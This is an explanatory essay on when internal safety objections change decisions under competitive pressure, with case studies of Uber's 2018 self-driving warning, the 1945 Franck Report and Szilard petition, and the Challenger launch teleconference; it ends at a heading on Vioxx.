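# When internal safety dissent changes decisions at organizations racing competitors

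## What counts as dissent changing a decision

Internal safety dissent is an objection, on grounds of harm, to an organization's planned action from someone inside the organization or formally advising it. People have raised such objections in weapons programs, drug companies, aerospace firms and banks, and more recently at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A competitor was often close behind. Only some of these objections are known to have changed what the organization did.

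It can be hard to tell whether an objection changed a decision, as an invented case shows. A company is a week away from launching an insulin pump. A tester finds that in 3 of 400 trials the pump delivered a second dose after a battery change, and asks the head of product to hold the launch. A rival plans to ship a similar pump within the month. The head of product delays the launch by two weeks, so the objection seems to have worked. But the packaging supplier was already running ten days late, and the pump ships with the same software as before.

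### Terms

NASA distinguishes dissent from other disagreement among its staff. A dissenting opinion there needs a sound rationale, a judgment that the matter deserves review by higher management, and a request from the individual that the objection be recorded and resolved. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA slides, lists remarks that do not qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) give a similar definition in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and add that the person must judge the decision to be against the agency's interests.

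Internal safety dissent is narrower than formal dissent because the objection has to concern harm, but it is also broader because a worried email counts as much as a filed form. Counting only filed dissents would miss much serious disagreement. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on without resolution. In their account, the most common kind arises when a program has accepted a technical risk and someone still strongly disagrees but files nothing.

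A race is a contest in which decision-makers believe that a rival will gain if they slow down. The belief need not be true. If the rival's pump has failed its own tests and will not ship for a year, the head of product is still in a race for as long as nobody at the company knows it. (The decision-maker is the person or body whose approval the action needs, here the head of product.)

A course change is a delay, redesign, added condition or cancellation that would probably not have happened without the dissent. Adding a warning label counts, and so does cancelling a product, so success is usually a matter of degree. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) makes the same argument about intelligence analysts' warnings to governments, and grades them on five levels from full success to complete failure. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because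 the Biden administration received and fully accepted them, even though the invasion went ahead. A course change requires more than acceptance, which seems fair because a company can call off its own launch, while a government cannot call off another country's invasion.

Sidelining means leaving dissenters without influence by ignoring, bypassing, reassigning, discrediting or dismissing them. If the head of product reads the trial data, asks how the tester ran the trials and concludes that a faulty test rig produced the three double doses, the tester has lost the argument on its merits but has not been sidelined. If the head of product instead moves the tester to another project to stop the emails, the tester has been sidelined, even if the rig was faulty. Ikani likewise allows that leaders may properly dismiss a warning if they do so on its substance.

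The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names, exit and voice, to what an unhappy member of an organization can do. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and notes that a person can do both. A tester who emails the head of product is using voice, one who resigns without explanation is using exit, and one who resigns and tells the board why is using both. If the tester gives no explanation, the company may well assume the reason was pay. Insiders can also act as a cautionary faction, a group that presses together for delay, redesign, limits or cancellation. The decision-maker then has to consider that several people might leave at once.

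### The steps a warning passes through

Ikani divides intelligence warning into three parts: analysts must understand the threat in time, the organization must get the warning to the right people, and those people must be receptive. For an organization in a race, it helps to divide the process into five steps: someone must voice the concern, and the concern must then reach the decision-maker, meet the burden of proof, withstand the argument about the rival, and keep its effect afterwards.

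Voicing a concern is easy to overlook as a step because the evidence often already exists. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, distinguish signs and indications from warnings, and argue that research on why governments fail to prevent conflicts relies too heavily on lack of political will as an explanation. Three double doses in a spreadsheet are a sign, and they become a warning when the tester tells somebody what could happen to a patient. If the tester never does, it makes little sense to blame the head of product for refusing to listen.

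In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless until it has reached the decision-maker and convinced them. The decision-maker "must know that he has been warned." By that standard, a line on page forty of a test report has not reached the head of product, even if the report is on their desk. Ikani takes from earlier work on surprise attacks the idea that warnings yield diminishing returns after a critical point, because countermeasures take time to organize. For example, a company warned a week before launch can hold its shipments, but a month after launch it has to find the patients who received the product.

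The burden of proof is the rule, written or unwritten, about who must make their case before the default changes, the people who think an action is safe or the people who think it is dangerous. Suppose a launch goes ahead unless someone proves that a pump is dangerous. Three failures in 400 tests may not be enough, especially if the tester cannot reproduce them. If the launch instead waits until someone shows that the pump is safe, the launch team must account for those same three failures. Requiring very strong evidence of danger also carries risks. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planning around an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that the search for certainty can end very badly.

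A decision-maker may believe the warning and still refuse to act, because acting has drawbacks when an adversary is watching. Ikani recounts that Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War but were reluctant to mobilize, because mobilization would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war themselves. The company can similarly argue that if it waits, the competitor's pump will reach patients first and may be worse. More trial data will not settle that argument, because the dispute is no longer about the company's own pump.

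The decision also has to last. Ikani's framework ends when leaders take in the warning and consider what to do, but a company can weaken its decision later. The head of product can grant a two-week delay on Monday and take back one week on Thursday, or keep the full delay but cancel the extra tests it was meant for.

A choice that helps a warning at one step can hurt it at another. Ikani points out that analysts may simplify their findings to persuade policymakers. If a tester drops the "3 in 400" and writes "the pump double-doses," the head of product will probably read the warning sooner, but the claim will be much easier to refute in the meeting.

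### Judging whether the dissent mattered

Political scientists have met this problem when campaign groups attend environmental treaty talks and then take some credit for the treaty. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, propose that influence has occurred when a group intentionally transmits information that alters negotiators' behavior. Neither attending the talks nor getting the desired result is enough. They call for using several types of data, sources and methods, and for controlling for over-determination, in which more than one cause was enough to produce the outcome.

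To judge whether dissent changed a decision, a researcher can compare what the organization planned before the objection, preferably as recorded in a dated schedule or draft approval, with what it did afterwards. The next step is to look for records from the time that connect the objection to the change, such as minutes, emails or a revised test plan. The researcher also needs to consider whether cost, a technical failure or outside pressure would have produced the same change anyway.

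In the pump case, the supplier accounts for ten of the fourteen days, which leaves at most four for the tester. The unchanged software suggests that nobody used those four days to look into the double doses, so the delay is weak evidence of a course change. A change is better evidence if it matches the content of the objection and doesn't merely come after it. The evidence would be much stronger if the revised schedule had set aside time for battery tests, or if the company had shipped a software patch for the battery fault, because late packaging explains neither.

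Records from the time matter because people's later accounts may not be reliable. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies and then, two years later, to report what those strategies had been. He found that 58 percent of the later accounts did not agree with the earlier ones, and attributed the errors to faulty memory or to attempts to show past behavior in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective Reports In Organizational Research*, reexamined the study and disputed its conclusions. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had not fully represented important aspects of the research. Given this dispute, it is best not to treat the 58 percent as a general error rate. Still, dissenters and chief executives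 both have reasons to remember their own part favorably, and a memo written the week before a launch cannot have been influenced by what happened afterward.

The test will miss some real influence. A manager who expects the testers to object may drop a risky feature before anyone writes an objection, and then there is no earlier plan to compare with. The threat of a formal dissent can also delay a program's decisions, which Hyde and colleagues list as one form of churn.

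### Gaps and distortions in the record

Disasters lead to inquiries, in which investigators take testimony, publish the emails and name the person who objected. When a warning succeeds, usually nothing happens, and as Grabo put it, "A non-event attracts no attention." It is also rarely possible to prove that the warning averted the disaster. Ikani finds the same imbalance in the study of intelligence, where scholars have mostly examined single failures, while successes are less visible and often stay classified. Drawing on an earlier writer, Ikani adds that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms," because they leave time to avert the threat.

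A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose staff at various companies raise 100 serious warnings. Managers act on 60 and overrule 40, and 5 of the 40 are followed by disaster. Inquiries examine only those 5. Managers acted on most of the warnings, and only one in eight of those they overruled came before a disaster, but a reader of the inquiries would find that managers overruled every warning and that every dissenter was right.

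*Stifling Dissent*, a Project On Government Oversight review of official dissent channels at six US federal agencies, found that many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them reported none. It also found few public success stories. NASA's slides, by contrast, refer to numerous examples of dissenting opinions that led to changes. These accounts could both be true, since agencies have little reason to publicize problems they fixed quietly but good reason to tell their own staff that the channel works.

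Hindsight distorts the cases that do get written up. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, had people judge how likely various events had been. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, even when the reported outcome was false. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts they thought relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told and what other people had known at the time. After an accident, people therefore overestimate how obvious it was beforehand that one email among hundreds mattered.

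Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failed ones, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, have such similar descriptions that they may be a single project. Whatever the exact size of the effect, an easy precaution is to ask what else the manager was dealing with that week and how many earlier alarms had come to nothing.

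Historical cases can still show, often in great detail, how a warning got through or where it stopped. But they can't show how often warnings succeed, because they aren't a random sample of all the warnings people have raised.

### Two kinds of error

A dissenter who changes a decision may stop something safe rather than something harmful. The tester's rig may be faulty, or the pump's fault may be real but so rare that a two-week delay does more harm to patients who need the pump than the double doses would. A later accident does not show that the objection was well founded when the tester made it, because people can be right by luck.

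False alarms also make later warnings less credible. According to Ikani, one significant reason the French and German governments did not believe American warnings about Ukraine was the memory of the intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier.

Yet a warning can deserve action even if it is probably wrong. If a harmful launch would cost twenty times as much as a delay, and a delay would let the company find and fix the fault, then on expected cost alone the head of product should delay whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 20. At a chance of 1 in 10, delay is the better choice, even though nine in ten such delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. But if the head of product believes that sales lost to a rival make the delay four times as costly, the threshold rises to 1 in 5, and the same warning, on the same evidence, no longer justifies a delay. If the rival's pump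 is actually a year away, the company will have launched too early even though no one misread the safety data.

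## How warnings get lost before they reach the decision-maker

A warning can fail before anyone with the power to act considers it. The person who sees the danger may say nothing, or a manager may soften the warning or hold it back. The warning may also arrive too late or go to someone who has no say over the plan. Researchers who study employee voice have measured some of these failures, mostly in ordinary companies and clinics.

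### Silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Of the 40, 12 feared being labeled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, and 9 feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Enforcing a ban on retaliation therefore addresses only one of several reasons for silence.

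Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A whole team can know about a problem while the decision-maker hears no objection and assumes everyone agrees with the plan.

The figure of 34 out of 40 does not measure how often safety concerns go unspoken. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and a single occasion was enough to be counted among the 34. The subject they most often avoided was the competence of a colleague or boss.

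Fear may not be the main reason employees stay silent. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. Their measures of five such beliefs helped predict silence beyond what other known factors explained. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), lists the five: the boss identifies with whatever is being criticized, one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, one should not bypass the boss, one should not embarrass the boss, and speaking up has bad consequences. People who hold such beliefs often feel that an objection would be out of place, according to *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a trade article on the study from Ragan.

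The rules about data and about bypassing the boss are especially harmful when a launch date is close. If the tester in the insulin pump case waits to reproduce the fault, that may use up the week before launch. If the tester won't go over the boss's head, one busy manager can stop the warning by not answering an email.

### What managers do with bad news

Subordinates also play down negative information when reporting to superiors, according to several older studies cited by Milliken and colleagues. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor seemed to do this most, though the evidence on that is inconsistent.

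Small edits can add up until a warning loses its substance. The tester writes "three double doses in 400 trials, all after a battery change." The test lead reports "an intermittent dosing anomaly," and the quality director tells the head of product that "a few test items remain open." Each statement is true, but the last one gives no reason to delay. If each of three people passes on the substance of a warning four times out of five, the substance reaches the decision-maker only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

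Managers who pass a warning on intact have some reason to expect a cool reception. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which seeks to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends it. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes its three studies. In the first, which used data from 281 restaurants, managers tended to rate challengers as poorer performers. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who challenged or defended a policy or practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third, which put undergraduates into 51 four-person management teams, challengers again got lower evaluations and less support for their suggestions.

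People who speak up are not always penalized. Burris (2022) acknowledges research in which they get better performance ratings. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two newer studies, one of 315 leader–follower pairs in China and one of 528 American adults who imagined themselves as corporate leaders. In both, leaders saw challengers as threats and gave them less power, but they did not feel threatened by challengers who also helped them a great deal, for example with a heavy workload. A good relationship alone may not be enough to get warnings raised or heard. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to raise objections about risk, and that leaders were no more receptive to objections from people they felt close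 to.

This research explains why a sensible test lead might choose the phrase "intermittent dosing anomaly." It also suggests a dissenter with a record of useful work on the product has a better chance of being heard than a stranger from another department. But the studies relied on performance ratings and imagined scenarios, which are quite different from a real decision to stop a launch, and none tested whether managers reject well-founded safety warnings more often than poor ones.

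### Reporting systems

A hotline lets employees go around a manager who might block them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to provide internal reporting systems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 public companies. Firms that received more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower.

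The effect on lawsuits looks modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* cites a 2018 version of the study, in which an increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less in total settlements. For a company facing 26 lawsuits, that is about one fewer. The system may not have caused even that difference, since well-run companies could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

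It is also unclear how far the result applies to safety dissent. Human-resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9 percent of the reports, and workplace safety made up 8.1 percent. There was no separate category for planned products that might hurt their users. Hotlines are built for reports of broken rules, but the head of product who wants to launch the pump on schedule may not be breaking any.

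In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), an article for managers, Welch and Stubben report that second-hand reports and reports with few details were especially useful for avoiding litigation and fines. Compliance officers told them that some people first file a report with few details to see who will come and talk to them, then tell that person the rest face to face. An organization that screens out safety warnings that lack solid data will never hear the rest from those people. A reporting system can also do harm if nobody acts on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that such a system can create a false impression of compliance.

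### Rejected ideas that survived

An idea that is rejected at first can still be adopted later. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a health-care team for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that members had raised with people who had more power. Most were initially rejected. But 49 ideas, about 24 percent of the total, appeared to be rejected and were eventually put into practice because colleagues continued to support them. This sometimes worked even after the person who first raised the idea had left the team or stopped arguing for it.

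*How the Best Teams Keep Good Ideas Alive* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes a nurse who told a doctor that phone calls were crowding out her clinic work and suggested ways to handle them. The doctor thanked her but said the problem was too big to fix. Other team members kept bringing up the idea while she was on maternity leave, and by the time she returned, the team was trying out new ways to route calls.

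The ideas had failed at first for fairly ordinary reasons. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024), a later review by two of the same researchers and others, reports that listeners often thought the ideas were unimportant or infeasible, or did not understand the problems of other jobs. People with more power were also reluctant to give up work they saw as theirs or take on work they did not want.

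The review describes five ways in which ideas survived:

- Allies repeatedly vouched for the idea.
- The person who raised it persisted, while others helped develop it.
- The people who would lose work and those who would gain it shaped the change together.
- Someone named a specific weakness, and the team then solved it.
- A new event revived an idea that had stalled.

The researchers found that the surest way to kill an idea was to raise no specific issue with it, since its supporters then had nothing to fix. A dissenter is therefore better off hearing "three failures could be the test rig" than "thanks, we'll think about it," because they can answer the specific objection by repeating the test on a borrowed rig.

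This is hard to apply to a race mainly because of time. The 49 ideas took between 41 and 74 weeks to go from first mention to implementation. Most were suggestions for running a clinic better, which lose little by waiting, while an objection to a launch loses most of its value on launch day. Colleagues can still use the same tactics, but they have to start within hours and have the arguments ready. The study also covers only one team, so its 24 percent figure doesn't show how often objections are revived elsewhere.

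### The Uber email

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed a safety warning to Uber executives and lawyers, including the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer. The unit was competing with Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which had begun running cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017. The journalist Amir Efrati made the email public that December in the technology publication *The Information*.

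Miller wrote in an email that the test cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Miller also described a car that had left the road and driven along a sidewalk, and reported getting a weak response when trying to have someone look into it. Miller proposed cutting the number of cars on the road by 85 percent.

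Five days later, on the evening of March 18, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver had been looking at a phone.

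The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk and ineffective oversight of drivers among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In October 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

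Miller's warning avoided most of the problems described so far. It was specific, proposed a remedy, and went to people who could have taken cars off the road that day. It could still get lost because the unit had no safety manager whose job was to investigate such a message and answer it by a set date. Without one, a busy executive can sincerely intend to deal with an alarming email and still put it off.

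It is unclear what a faster answer would have achieved. Miller did not predict that the software would fail to recognize a person outside a crosswalk, but his complaint about drivers closely matches what the NTSB later found. Five days was little time to retrain drivers, but the company could have parked cars in that time, and cutting the fleet by 85 percent would probably have kept that car off that road.

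### The Chicago scientists in 1945

In 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, had a longer chain of command and far stricter secrecy. Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, surrendered in May. Joseph Rotblat had already left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, but most of the scientists with doubts stayed and raised them through official channels. Many of them worked under Arthur Compton at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

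Compton also sat on a four-member Scientific Panel with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel advised the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to consider atomic policy. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Compton then told the Chicago scientists that the panel would soon meet and take their views. The scientists did not know the committee had already made its recommendation.

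A group of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on June 11. The Franck Report argued that if the United States launched a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed for international control of atomic weapons and set off an arms race. The group proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

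Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on June 12. Stimson's office told them that he was out of town, and Compton left the report there with a covering letter that argued against it. He wrote that the group's report left out the possibilities that holding back the bomb might lengthen the war and cost lives, and that without military use the world might not grasp the need for sacrifices to secure peace. No evidence shows that Stimson ever read the report.

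The Scientific Panel met at Los Alamos on June 16. Its members told the Interim Committee that their colleagues' proposals ranged from a purely technical demonstration to the military use most likely to bring surrender. This summary was accurate, but it reduced the Franck group's argument about trust and an arms race to one end of a range. The panel advised that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Its members also said they had no special competence in political and military problems, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had known very little about the military situation in Japan. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation.

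Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures, including Szilard's. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Oppenheimer did not allow an earlier version to circulate at Los Alamos.

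The petition's journey took longer than the time that remained:

| Date in 1945 | What happened to the petition | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Szilard gave it to Compton | Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany |
| July 24 | Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols | |
| July 25 | Nichols sent it to General Leslie Groves, head of the project | The army issued the order to drop the bomb |
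| July 26 | Groves had it | The Allies published surrender terms, the Potsdam Declaration |
| August 1 | Groves sent it to Stimson's office | |
| August 6 | It was still in Stimson's files | The United States bombed Hiroshima |

Szilard's petition took thirteen days to reach Stimson's office, and Truman never saw it. Compton held it for five of those days and Groves for seven. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Stimson, later recorded that it went no further because the question was already settled and the president was out of the country.

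Compton also enclosed a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Compton wrote in the covering letter that he preferred this option too. But "military demonstration" could mean an attack on a city or something much milder, so a reader could take the poll as support for the existing plan. The scientists who meant something milder had no way to correct that reading.

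### Whether delivery would have mattered

Much of the record suggests that this routing made no difference, because the people in charge had already made up their minds. The Interim Committee had made its recommendation ten days before Franck's group finished. Compton and Lawrence later recalled that people at the May 31 meeting had discussed a demonstration over lunch and seen too many problems with it, such as the risk that the bomb would fail to explode. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote in a June 27 memo that the United States should give Japan a few days' warning. Stimson received the memo, but the plan stayed the same.

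But the target list and the surrender terms were still open. Stimson took Kyoto off the list over Groves's objections, and Truman backed him as late as July. On July 2 Stimson advised Truman that Japan would be more likely to surrender if it could keep its emperor as a constitutional monarch, and the Allies dropped language allowing this only shortly before publishing the declaration on July 26. Szilard's petition asked for detailed surrender terms, which Truman's advisers were still debating while the petition was on Compton's desk.

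By the time Groves passed the petition on, an official could have replied that its main condition had been met, since the Allies had published surrender terms and Japan's prime minister had dismissed them. The signatories could have answered that the terms did not mention the emperor's future or an atomic bomb, but nobody debated this in front of Truman.

On this evidence, delivering the Franck Report promptly would probably not have led to a demonstration. Delivering the petition promptly would have had a somewhat better chance of affecting the terms or the warning. That chance was still small, because Stimson, who had far more influence than 70 scientists, was already making a similar case and did not prevail. The record does not establish that Truman considered the scientists' case and rejected it. Groves later described the president's decision as one of noninterference, a choice not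 to upset existing plans. Preparations would continue unless somebody gave Truman a reason to stop them, and the people who held the petition did not have to justify keeping it from him.

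## Who has to prove what: Challenger and Vioxx

A warning can reach the right people in time and still fail because nobody can prove it. Early evidence of danger is usually thin, so the side that bears the burden of proof tends to lose.

The space shuttle's early record shows how much can depend on which side has to prove its case. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But even if every flight had carried a 12 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of 24 straight successes (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05). Nobody could have used that record alone to prove either that the shuttle was dangerous or that the risk was below one in ten.

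### The Challenger teleconference

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Challenger was due to launch from Florida at 9:38 a.m. on January 28, 1986. The afternoon before, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The O-rings had never been colder than 53°F on any earlier flight.

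Testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* gives a detailed account of that evening. On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to move into place. He likened it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened so far that the backup ring would not seal either. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do it with. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back. (OpenAI's testers had similar trouble backing up their doubts in 2025, before the company released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.)

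Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the data did not change the existing reasons for flying. He also complained, perhaps only to the people in the room with him, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Under such a rule, he said, NASA might have to wait until April.

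Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion at Thiokol lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had got past the O-rings on earlier flights. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. They relied partly on tests in which an O-ring had sealed with a cut 0.125 inches deep, more than twice the worst erosion on one of these joints in flight, which was 0.053 inches.

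At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person for a delay. Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell the officials above them in the launch chain about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

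Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice until several days later that the roles had switched. The engineers could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on Challenger, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

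By his own account, Hardy would have opposed the launch if Thiokol's managers had repeated their first recommendation. This gave them something close to a veto, but they reversed their recommendation because they thought they needed proof to use it.

### The missing flights

Thiokol's engineers had better evidence than they realized. During the call, someone objected that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was unlikely to be the cause. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot on the flight at 53°F, but he was comparing only two flights. The managers compared the temperatures only of flights on which O-rings had shown damage. Those seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, give no clear sign on their own that temperature mattered.

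The Rogers Commission added the flights that had come back with undamaged O-rings, and the pattern became obvious:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300 (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for "coldest" was chosen after seeing the results. Finding the pattern required counting the flights without damage, but it didn't require a new experiment.

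In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a model to 23 of the earlier launches. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger launched, and about a 2 percent chance at 60°F. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the first, because no earlier shuttle had flown with O-rings anywhere near as cold as 31°F. The statisticians were also working after the accident, so they knew what to look for, and nobody on the call did.

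Even so, the estimate shows why asking for proof of failure was a mistake. At a 13 percent risk, the launch would most likely have succeeded, so even a perfect analysis could not have shown that the seals would fail. But it could have shown that waiting for warmer weather would make a disaster about six times less likely, which is a much better basis for deciding whether to launch. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

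### Gradual acceptance or knowing pressure

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly also thought management was under a lot of pressure to launch, and the Online Ethics Center notes that he described Mason as pressing for a launch. On this account, the managers knew their engineers thought the launch was unsafe and put the customer first.

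The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in the 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argued that the decision to launch grew out of years of smaller ones, through a process she called the normalization of deviance. People find something that departs from the design, decide after some analysis that it is acceptable, and treat it as normal when nothing bad happens. The next, slightly larger departure then looks acceptable by comparison, so the departures can grow without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives.

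The history of the O-rings fits this description well. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, inspectors found a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. By 1984 Marshall was accepting a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, a margin of about 5 percent, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and apparently never sealed.

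Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold that applied until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. This should have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. But Mulloy could waive the constraint himself, and did so six times in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved the launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because the agency treated each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

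Boisjoly had shared some of this confidence, testifying that he had been comfortable flying under conditions similar to those of earlier flights. He changed his mind after the nozzle damage, and in July 1985 he wrote to Lund that flying without fear of failure had been a mistake. His earlier confidence supports Vaughan because it suggests the managers' assumptions were common among capable engineers and not simply an excuse.

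Gradual acceptance explains the evening of January 27 less well. A launch at 26°F was far outside previous experience, so people who trusted experience should have been more cautious than usual. Pressure from an important customer helps explain why Thiokol's managers were not more cautious. But a knowing gamble is hard to reconcile with Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol, and Mason and Lund remembered the final review as a calm discussion of the facts. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. The best explanation is probably that years of tolerated erosion had made flying the default, and Marshall's displeasure led Thiokol's managers to accept that default without noticing.

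The competitive pressure in this case came more from a schedule and a contract than from a direct rival, since nobody was about to launch a competing shuttle. Mulloy worried about waiting until April, and Thiokol worried about its customer. In another July 1985 memo, Boisjoly cited possible competition as a reason for caution, warning that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem soon. Thiokol set up a task force the next month, but it got so little support that engineer Robert Ebeling began an October report with the word "HELP!"

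### Vioxx before approval

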